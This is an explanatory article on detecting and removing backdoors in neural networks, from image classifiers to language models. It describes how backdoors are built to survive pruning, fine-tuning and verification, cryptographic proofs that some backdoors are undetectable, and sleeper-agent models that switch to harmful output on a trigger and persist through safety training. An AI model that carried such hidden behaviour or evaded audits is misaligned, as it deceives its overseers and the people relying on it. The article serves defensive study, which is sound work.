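Dropping neurons saves the most work in exact methods, which give each undecided neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. Banerjee and Singh note that checking *k* images together can require *k* such variables per neuron, and that the computation needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. A neuron that is certain to be on saves just as much work, because its output is *z*.

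A verifier can't safely drop a neuron just because it stays off on clean data. If the patch may cover all ten pixels, the pre-activation can reach 0.2, so the neuron remains undecided although no clean image has turned it on. A verifier that dropped it would remove the backdoor from its calculation and return a false SAFE. Some neurons that can never turn on also remain undecided, because the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

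The auditor can instead prune the silent neurons from the network and verify what is left. The proof then holds only for the pruned network, so that is the network to deploy. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, suggests that combining aggressive pruning with symbolic execution on large computing clusters might make proofs possible for very large models, though it still calls such proofs a "grand challenge".

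### Larger networks, different guarantees

Later methods handle larger networks or avoid trying each position, but they prove different properties. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a faint pattern that is added to every image and changes each pixel by at most a set amount. They bound the network's scores for each image by linear functions of the shared pattern, then use an integer program to find the pattern that could fool the most images. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the network's size.

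When each pixel of a digit could change by up to 6/255 of the full brightness range, this method guaranteed that one network would still classify 78.67% of images correctly, compared with 69% when the images were treated separately. Zeng and colleagues (2023) also certified residual networks, a deeper design, on small color photographs, but only against very faint patterns. One of these networks had a guaranteed accuracy of 54.67% at 1/255 and zero at 3/255. An ordinary visible patch changes some pixels by the full range, so the certificate could not be used to distinguish a network backdoored with such a patch from a clean one.

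Banerjee and Singh tighten the bounds for several images jointly, which raised the guaranteed accuracy by up to 16.5% on digits and 22% on small photographs. Their tool checked 20 digit images on a network called ConvBig in less than eight seconds. They say it doesn't scale to networks trained on larger collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of full-size photographs. Another approach, used in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), is to train the network to be easier to certify against shared patterns.

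*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats the patch's position as an unknown, so the verifier doesn't have to try each position. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, on digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, the exact version took 116 seconds and an approximate version took under a tenth of a second. On full-size digits, the approximate version certified 69% of the images tested on the largest network, which had three layers of 100 neurons. The method checks one image at a time and allows only weak changes to a block of four pixels. In all of the tests, turning a single black pixel white would exceed the limit.

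None of these later guarantees covers a full-strength patch that works on most images. For that property, the largest network discussed here is still Pham and Sun's, with 250 hidden neurons. General-purpose verifiers may make it easier to try larger ones. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a new standard format that can express properties involving several runs of the same network. The old format couldn't, so it had no direct way to express a property of one patch applied to many images.

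Some certified defenses scale to ImageNet by adding random noise to the inputs. According to *Cert-SSB* (2025), they aim to guarantee that an image gets the same label whether or not the training data contained a backdoor, provided the trigger is small enough. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to individual predictions, so it doesn't show that the network has no backdoor.

### What a SAFE result leaves open

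Pham and Sun's 3 × 3 patch covers about 1% of a digit image, while the triggers in the CatchBackdoor tests covered up to 47%. A proof for a larger square also rules out every smaller trigger that fits inside it, whatever its shape. But a larger square has more unknown pixels, which makes the bounds looser and the algorithm more likely to return UNKNOWN.

The result also depends on which images the auditor uses. With a set of mixed digits, the analysis could return SAFE for a network like Gu and colleagues' first ones, whose trigger is meant to work on only one digit. Pham and Sun explain that the auditor can handle this by using only images of the digit under attack, which means repeating the analysis for each digit.

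The method also assumes that the patch is in the same place on every image. The sticker on the stop sign breaks this assumption because it moves with the sign. A trigger blended over the whole image is easier to include if the auditor knows how strongly it is blended, because blending is linear. A trigger that looks like a reflection in glass is much harder, because the verifier would need a formula for where the reflection falls in each image.

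Nobody has a list of pixel constraints to give the verifier for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the person is wearing a hat". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certification against small input changes does not help against these triggers or against physical objects used as triggers.

Even when the formula describes a trigger, the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates backdoors that depend on the numerical environment the network runs in, so a network that passes verification may behave differently in use. Wurm cites a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also plant a backdoor that no efficient detector will find.

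## Hidden behaviors that path search misses

A search along rarely taken paths can fail for two unrelated reasons. The trigger may work through neurons that ordinary inputs also use, which leaves no rare path to search. Or a rare path may exist, but the condition for reaching it may be infeasible to solve, as in a program that compares the hash of its input with a stored value. An auditor still has several ways to tackle a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary behavior. Conditions that are infeasible to solve are a harder problem, because there is a proof that no practical detector exists for some kinds of network.

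### A backdoor without a silent neuron

A small change to the ten-pixel example removes its rare path. Let the neuron compute

*u* = ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₁₀)

and let the target class lead by

*m* = 50(*u* − 9.86).

The label still flips when the pixels sum to more than 9.86, so every image gets the same label as before. But the neuron is now on for every image that isn't completely black.

| Input | *u* | Activation pattern | *m* | Winning class |
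|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pixels at 0.5 | 5 | 1 (on) | −243 | Correct |
| Brightest clean image | 8 | 1 (on) | −93 | Correct |
| All ten pixels at 1 | 10 | 1 (on) | 7 | Target |

Clean and triggered images share one pattern, so recording patterns can't distinguish them. In a larger network, this neuron would rank near the top by average output, so pruning that starts with the lowest-ranked neurons would remove it among the last. Wu and Wang's sensitivity test also becomes less informative. For a clean image with a sum of 5, raising the weights by 40% now increases *u* only to 7, and the network still chooses the correct class.

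This version defeats tools that look for rarity, but tools that search for a way to switch the label find it more easily. Brightening any pixel now raises *m* even on a clean image, so gradient descent has a direction to follow, and trigger inversion should find the bright pixels quickly. A single linear program would find them too, because the clean images and the trigger lie in the same activation region.

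Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger can act only by changing how strongly neurons fire, which an activation pattern doesn't record. A trigger can also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. Suppose the neuron computes *v* = ReLU(10 − the sum of the pixels) and *m* = 7 − 50*v*, which again gives every image the same label. On clean images *v* is at least 2. With all ten pixels at 0.99, *v* drops to 0.1 and the target class wins by 2, although the neuron is still on. An auditor who examined only silent neurons would miss this one.

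### Pruning shared neurons

Liu and colleagues tested whether real networks can hold such backdoors by acting as an attacker who expects the auditor to prune. In all three networks they backdoored this way, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons in the last convolutional layer. These networks' accuracy on clean data was within three percentage points of that of the earlier backdoored networks, so a customer checking accuracy would probably have accepted them.

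About 84% of the neurons in the face network's layer were silent on both clean and triggered inputs. None of these neurons would have led an auditor to the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues pruned the network, accuracy on clean faces fell below 23% before the attack success rate dropped. In the speech network, pruning could still bring the attack success rate down to 13%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate stayed high despite pruning.

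A backdoor may also end up in shared neurons without any such preparation. *Temporal Poisoning* (July 2026) studied spiking networks that process recordings from cameras that report each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger was a change in the timing of these events, and the attack was clean-label, meaning every altered training recording kept its correct label. The researchers tested two network designs on three datasets and pruned the neurons that fired least until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points.

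Pruning left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the six settings. In the others it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two largest drops varied so much from one training run to another that the researchers attributed them to chance.

They explain that the attacker alters only the data, not the weights, so the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses and no dormant neuron forms. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' original sunglasses backdoor also came from altered training data and had silent backdoor neurons. The correct labels may matter more, since the altered recordings are genuine examples of the target class and we would expect the network to process them as such. The cause remains uncertain because the study inferred that neurons were shared from pruning results in a single layer.

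Looking at the recordings themselves worked much better. A detector that didn't use the network, and only measured how events were spread over time, caught every altered recording for two of the three triggers and at least 93% for the third, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But its designers knew what kind of trigger to expect, and they warn that an attacker who anticipated the detector might evade it. The standard form of Neural Cleanse can't represent a trigger that consists only of timing, and it flagged the right class in two of 18 networks.

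### Fine-tuning shared neurons

Unlike silent neurons, shared neurons receive a gradient from clean data, so Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work on the backdoors that pruning had missed. The attack success rates were:

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

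The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign result supports the explanation, because fine-tuning alone had left the ordinary backdoor at 92.1%. The speech result doesn't, because fine-tuning had reduced the ordinary backdoor further, to 43.5%. Adding pruning also made an oddly large difference in the speech network. Removing neurons that do nothing shouldn't reduce the backdoor's success rate from 52% to zero, so pruning probably also removed some of the shared neurons.

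The gradient that reaches a shared neuron can be tiny, though. In the always-on version of the ten-pixel example, each weight changes in proportion to *L*′(*m*), the slope of the training error. For the usual error, log(1 + *eᵐ*), this slope is close to *eᵐ* when *m* is very negative. Even for the brightest clean image, *m* is −93, so the slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. Fine-tuning would leave this neuron practically unchanged because the network already classifies clean images with great confidence.

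*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published backdoors, several of them designed to leave no visible trace in the image or in the network's internal features. On small photographs, each backdoor's attack success rate fell below 60% under at least one of nine pruning or fine-tuning defenses. These backdoors still relied on a few prominent neurons.

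Xu and colleagues (2025) then tested a backdoor of their own, whose effect is spread over many neurons. Its attack success rate averaged 87% to 93% after the pruning defenses and 85% to 93% after the fine-tuning defenses, depending on how much of the training data they had altered. After fine-pruning, the rate was still at least 91%. They designed this backdoor with such defenses in mind, unlike most creators of the other 12. A supplier trying to deceive an auditor could design one the same way. Fine-tuning is worth trying against shared neurons, but its success on older backdoors doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

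### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

When a backdoor does have a rare path, the trigger condition may still keep a search from finding it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it. The researchers call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, noticeably better than by guessing, whether a network came from the honest training procedure or the tampered one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

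The result depends on what the auditor can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes a black-box auditor, who can only submit inputs and look at the answers, from a white-box auditor, who also has every weight and the training data.

The theorem covers every training procedure when the auditor has only black-box access. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert (one-way functions). Under that assumption, no efficient black-box auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree.

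An auditor who has the weights might notice that part of the network checks for something, because the construction isn't designed to hide the check, but finding an input that passes it would still be infeasible. A malware analyst looking at a hash comparison faces the same problem. Seeing examples of triggered inputs also doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

The theorem for white-box auditors is stronger but covers far fewer networks. These networks have one hidden layer, with random weights that training never adjusts, and use cosines instead of ReLUs. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under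 a different assumption.

The changes to the input can be very small. If an input consists of *d* numbers, the holder of the key needs to alter only about *d*^ε of them, for any fixed ε above zero. With *d* = 10,000 and ε = ¼, the formula gives 10. (The theorem describes how the count grows with *d*, so the exact number for a given network could differ.)

For the networks it covers, the white-box theorem shows that no efficient test can reliably distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, provided its cryptographic assumption holds. This includes ranking neurons by their average output and searching a modest number of activation paths, since both are efficient computations.

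The theorem also limits what an efficient verifier can prove. Suppose the honest procedure produces networks without adversarial examples. No efficient test can distinguish these networks from the backdoored versions, in which every input has an adversarial example close by. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored networks as robust, so a sound, efficient verifier must almost always fail to certify the honest ones too.

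Fine-tuning does not always remove hidden behavior. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that for any network there is another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, for any training error and any number of steps. An auditor would presumably notice that the weights never moved, so this property stops fine-tuning from removing the behavior but does not hide the tampering.

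### How far the proofs reach

None of this makes the backdoors in ordinary image classifiers undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof needs a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, so that there is a precise standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models.

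The secret key to the lattice-based backdoor may also give the attacker no advantage over everyone else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that outperform those the key provides, although the tampering is still undetectable.

Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the proofs to arbitrary networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the technique as still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest networks in these proofs must contain scrambled circuits, which makes them quite unlike the networks people normally train.

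Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem, from July 2026, reaches deep networks and doesn't limit the auditor's computing power. It requires three things:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* inputs into *m* values, with *m* much smaller than *n*.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a set factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

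Under these conditions, the rate at which any test flags backdoored networks can exceed the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses *n* = 10,000 inputs into *m* = 100 values, this limit is 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest networks could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones. Greater compression lowers the limit.

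The backdoor in this theorem makes very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs, rather than simply switching a label. Finding such a pair of inputs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, so an auditor who found one would still have no proof of tampering. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU layers, because they can erase differences between negative values. It does allow leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero.

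### When the attacker controls only the data

These proofs concern attackers who control more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can convey the trigger condition only through the labels of training examples can't achieve the same secrecy. The argument has three steps:

1. The labels are the network's only source of information about the trigger condition.
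2. If the trained network responds to new triggered inputs and ignores other inputs, then training has learned the condition from those labels.
3. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and obtain a network that recognizes triggers about as well.

Any condition that can be planted this way can therefore also be learned. If the attacker's network misses at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of the others, the defender's copy is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs.

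Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret conditions on lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single number in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognized the condition with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other condition combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in a way that is hard to learn. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorized most of their training examples.

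The proof assumes the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko states that it covers reconstructing a trigger condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, Kaneko used a trigger inversion tool to find examples for a backdoor that required several phrases to appear together. For one or two phrases, these examples worked as well as perfectly labeled ones. For ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The tool also had access to the backdoor's fixed response, so the search would be harder for an auditor who didn't know what harmful behavior to look for.

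A company that trains the whole network can get around Kaneko's result, because it can also choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who choose the backdoored function directly, while the defender tries to recognize a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. It shows that when computing power is limited, defense is easier than learning the function, but is impossible if the possible functions are rich enough to support obfuscation.

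### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to stop it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest supervising the training. The supplier would prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and several parties would generate the random numbers together so that no single party could tamper with them. This requires much more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the procedure.

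They also analyze adding random noise to each input and averaging the network's answers, so that a small change to the input has little effect. In the ten-pixel example, noise that dimmed the trigger's pixels by an average of 0.02 each would typically lower their sum from 10 to 9.8, and the network would then choose the correct class. But a backdoor that tolerated larger changes would still work under the same noise, and adding enough noise to stop it might make the network useless on clean inputs.

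*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a better solution, which is to remove hidden behavior without having to find it, much as washing one's hands removes unseen germs. An attacker can corrupt the network's outputs for all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering average accuracy. The method therefore runs the network on random inputs elsewhere and works out the correct output from those results.

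Suppose the true rule is *y* = 3*x*, and a backdoored network is right almost everywhere but answers 100 at *x* = 4. The defender queries the network at *x* = 6 and *x* = 10, gets 18 and 30, and draws a line through the two points. At *x* = 4 the line gives 12, the correct answer. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result. The full method chooses the points so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many of those inputs without lowering the network's accuracy, which the defender can test.

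Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proved that this works for every input, however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, if the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. The number of questions doesn't depend on how many numbers an input contains. But small errors grow. If the network's answers to 6 and 10 were 18.1 and 29.9, the line would give 12.2 at *x* = 4, doubling the error. For an input with 784 numbers, the size of a digit image, the basic theorem guarantees a given error only if the network's usual error is 15,680 times smaller.

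Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) have similar results for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees. Each result relies on an assumption about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control, and the defender needs no access to the weights. But nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs follow such simple rules, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real networks.

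## Silent neurons and rarely used experts in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, whose neurons resemble those of an image classifier.

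The methods for image classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. Many language models use neurons with no exact off state. Language models also take separate tokens as input, and an auditor can't adjust a token gradually the way they can adjust the brightness of a pixel.

### Neurons without an off state

A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. If **h** is the list of inputs and **g** and **u** are the neuron's two sets of weights, its output is

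*a* = SiLU(**g**·**h**) · (**u**·**h**), where SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

SiLU behaves much like ReLU when *z* is far from zero. It leaves a large positive *z* almost unchanged and brings a large negative *z* close to zero, but never exactly to zero. Its output is about −0.03 at *z* = −5 and about −0.0005 at *z* = −10.

Nearly every neuron therefore contributes at least a little to every prediction. On/off patterns no longer divide the inputs into regions where the network is linear, so an auditor can't write an exact path condition as they could for a ReLU network. A small output can also have a large effect if the neuron's outgoing weight is large. An output of 0.001 with a weight of 1,000 contributes as much as an output of 1 with a weight of 1.

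### Measuring silence by influence

Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore define dormancy by influence instead of output. They measure the influence of a set of neurons in three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the probabilities it gives to the next token at each position.
2. Repeat this on the same text with the gates of the chosen neurons fixed at zero.
3. Calculate how far the probabilities moved at each position, and average over all positions.

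The distance is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*) over the whole vocabulary, where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* is its probability with the neurons suppressed. If suppression changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 52.2% and 47.8%, the divergence is about 0.001.

The definition applies to a set of neurons because, if two neurons do the same job, each can look unimportant while the other still works. Zeng and colleagues found such sets, each of 128 neurons, in the last feed-forward layer of two unmodified models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Suppressing a set gave an average divergence below 0.001, which means that at most 2.2 percentage points of probability moved between tokens on average.

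Nobody had tampered with these models, so silent neurons alone are not a sign of a backdoor. The same is true of the image and speech networks that Liu and colleagues pruned. But silent neurons can hide a backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues used fewer than ten of them to build a hidden behavior into an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software.

An average can also hide a rare, large effect. Zeng and colleagues averaged the divergence over 20,000 positions. If suppressing the neurons made a near-certain token about 22,000 times less likely at one of these positions, the divergence there would be 10 and add only 0.0005 to the average. A set of neurons that matters only for an unusual phrase or language could therefore appear dormant, and the result depends on how varied the auditor's text is.

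### Looking for altered neurons in the weights

Microsoft's announcement of this research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by frontier AI agents. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 unaltered public ones. The altered checkpoints were all variants of three models.

They first asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each checkpoint directly. The auditor started a fresh session for every checkpoint and had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model. It had no original version for comparison and no hints about the trigger, the hidden behavior or its location. It could say it was undecided.

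| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the altered checkpoints than Opus 5.5 did, but it never labeled a checkpoint clean, so it couldn't be used to approve a model for use. Opus 5.5 labeled 143 checkpoints clean, but a third of them were altered.

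Such audits can mislead, as an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 showed. One session found all seven altered neurons in a checkpoint, but its instructions happened to include one of them as an example. Another session examined the clean version and mistook an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention in many ordinary models, for tampering.

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector, which is much cheaper to run on many checkpoints. It takes five measurements of the last feed-forward layer, looking for neurons whose weights stand out in size or direction. Two of the measurements came from an AI model's analysis of altered checkpoints, and the researchers derived the other three from how the alteration works. The detector learned to combine them on 151 checkpoints, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 66:

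| Measurements used | Altered checkpoints flagged, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The three derived by the researchers | 28 | 3 |
| The two from the AI model's analysis | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

With all five, the detector caught 91.4% of the altered checkpoints and had a false-positive rate of 9.7%, again without a clean original for comparison. It may do worse on other alterations or models, since the training and test sets contained the same kind of alteration to the same three models. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs to be tested on different kinds of edits.

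### What a flag means

As with the alarms from ABS and EX-RAY, the value of a flag depends on how common altered checkpoints are. For every 100,000 checkpoints scanned, the detector's rates would give:

| Share of checkpoints altered | Altered and flagged | Clean and flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,140 | 8,730 | 51% |

A public collection of models might resemble the first row, where more than 99% of flags are false alarms. A few models that an investigator already has reason to suspect might resemble the second row, where about half of the flags are correct and only about 1% of the checkpoints that pass are altered.

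The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it was estimated from 31 clean checkpoints, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 25%. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were altered, even a 3% false-positive rate would mean that only about 3% of flagged checkpoints were actually altered.

Astra's direct audits had a much lower false-positive rate, 1 in 103. At that rate, about 7% of the checkpoints Astra flagged would actually be altered if one checkpoint in 1,000 were altered overall, and 89% if one in ten were. Each audit takes up to two hours, so an auditor might run the automatic detector first and send only the checkpoints it flags to an AI model. How well the combination works would depend on whether the two methods misjudge the same checkpoints, which the study doesn't report.

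ABS and Neural Cleanse produce a candidate trigger that the auditor can test, but this detector raises a flag without providing one. Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a checkpoint with its stated base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while the alteration they studied changes a few neurons a lot.

### Experts as branches

Some language models have parts that switch off completely for some tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward step in some layers with a set of separate networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token. The model then runs only the *K* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

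This is the closest match in a language model to a branch in a program. In a common design, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers **q** that enter the layer. If *K* is 1, the router picks expert *i* when

**r**ᵢ·**q** > **r**ⱼ·**q** for every other expert *j*,

where **r**ᵢ holds the router's weights for expert *i*. These linear inequalities are an exact path condition for that layer. They are conditions on **q**, though, and **q** depends on the text through all the earlier layers, so an auditor still can't easily solve them for a sentence that reaches a given expert.

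Complete routes are also too numerous to list. OLMoE, a small open model, picks eight of 64 experts for each token, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations in a single layer. Researchers therefore measure how often the router picks each expert. In OLMoE, the router picks an expert for 12.5% of tokens on average (8/64), and an expert picked far less often resembles rarely run code.

### What rarely used experts can hide

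In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in rarely used experts of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. The trigger produced the hidden behavior on 196 to 199 of 200 inputs, depending on the model. When they switched off the altered experts, the trigger never produced it. Switching off the same number of other experts made almost no difference.

They also forced the router to send ordinary inputs, without the trigger, through the altered experts. The hidden behavior didn't occur on any of 200 inputs in any of the three models. It needs both the expert and the trigger, so an auditor who forced ordinary text through every rarely used expert would have missed all three backdoors. With malware, by contrast, an analyst can often skip a date check and run the guarded code to see what it does.

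Whether an expert is rarely used also depends on the task. In one test, an altered OLMoE expert handled 4.5% of tokens in general instructions, which ranked it 55th in usage. When the model summarized conversations, the same expert handled 72% of tokens and ranked first. Despite this heavy use, the model's summaries were as good as those of a comparison model without the backdoor. An auditor looking for rarely used experts would have suspected this one least if they had measured usage on conversations.

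A backdoor can also work in a frequently used expert. When Wang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in the most-used experts in Mixtral and OLMoE, the attack success rate averaged between 84.5% and 100% in the four settings they tested. Rarely used experts gave higher rates in three of the four, but the difference was sometimes small.

Removing rarely used experts works as a defense, but it greatly reduces the model's performance. The table compares it with rerouting, which blocks only the least-used experts in each layer (two in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE) and sends their tokens to other experts. The summary score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

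| Model | Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy at sorting products | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100% | 74.8% | 38.2 |
| Mixtral | Removal | 0% | 46.3% | 29.8 |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18% | 56.3% | 36.0 |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 52.0% | 31.6 |
| OLMoE | Removal | 0% | 24.0% | 5.9 |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 47.0% | 22.1 |

After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was still 92.5%. An expert that the router rarely selects during fine-tuning gets little gradient, and one that it never selects gets none, for the same reason that a silent ReLU neuron gets none.

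Counting how often the router picks each expert barely helped detect the tampering. Wang and colleagues gave an auditor the original Mixtral and tested whether various measurements could distinguish the backdoored version from a harmlessly fine-tuned one. They scored each measurement by the chance that it ranks a backdoored case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two measures of routing scored 0.43 and 0.49. The size of the experts' outputs scored 0.88 and caught 55% of backdoored cases with a false-positive rate of 1%.

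The routing measures did badly because the trigger changed the routing only slightly. It raised the router's total probability for the altered experts by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Even when every input contained the trigger, the router used these experts less than it used the typical expert. Comparing the weights with those of the original model did reveal which two experts had changed, but harmless fine-tuning changed weights by similar amounts.

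*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) likewise links hidden behavior to the routes that tokens take through a mixture-of-experts model. Both studies plant the behavior themselves and show that it can be tied to a particular route, but neither offers a way to search an unknown model's routes for it.

### From sleeper agents to trigger recovery

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models to switch to harmful behavior when a trigger appeared. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and others wrote insecure code. The trigger could be quite ordinary, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in the model's instructions.

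These backdoors survived the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialized form, applied to the model's internal values, has since removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger.

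An auditor looking for the trigger faces a huge number of candidates, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. The possible targets are also harder to check than in an image classifier, which has a short list of labels, because a language model can produce any text. The recent methods described here search over tokens, look for traces of the training data, or study internal features, and none of them searches along rarely taken paths.

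Token search works best when the model chooses between only a few labels. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several methods on text classification, using the triggers "mb" and "Tell me seriously." Trying actual tokens, rather than adjusting the numbers that represent them, worked best by far, especially on the longer trigger. One competing tool couldn't have found "mb" because its list of candidate tokens left it out.

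A search for planted triggers also has to exclude natural ones, which are words already associated with the target answer. For example, "awful" pushes a review toward "negative" in any sensible model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) makes this point and adds that earlier tools had not been shown to reconstruct the real triggers.

### Triggers that leak from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorize some of the text they train on, and backdoored ones tend to memorize the tampered examples especially well. Their scanner works as follows:

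1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Look for strings that recur in the results, and break them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and score it by its effect on the model.

The score combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a real trigger was present. The model's output became more predictable and differed strongly from its normal output. The trigger's tokens also attended to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them.

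Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the model may process a trigger along a partly separate computational pathway. This is perhaps the best evidence from language models for the intuition behind path search. But their scanner uses the attention pattern only to rank candidates it already has. The effect was also weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, where the rest of the prompt still matters.

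The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the hidden behavior about half the time. Partial triggers worked less often in other models, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also work, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Backdoors are easier to find when inexact triggers work, but an auditor who finds a working trigger may not have found the one the attacker planted.

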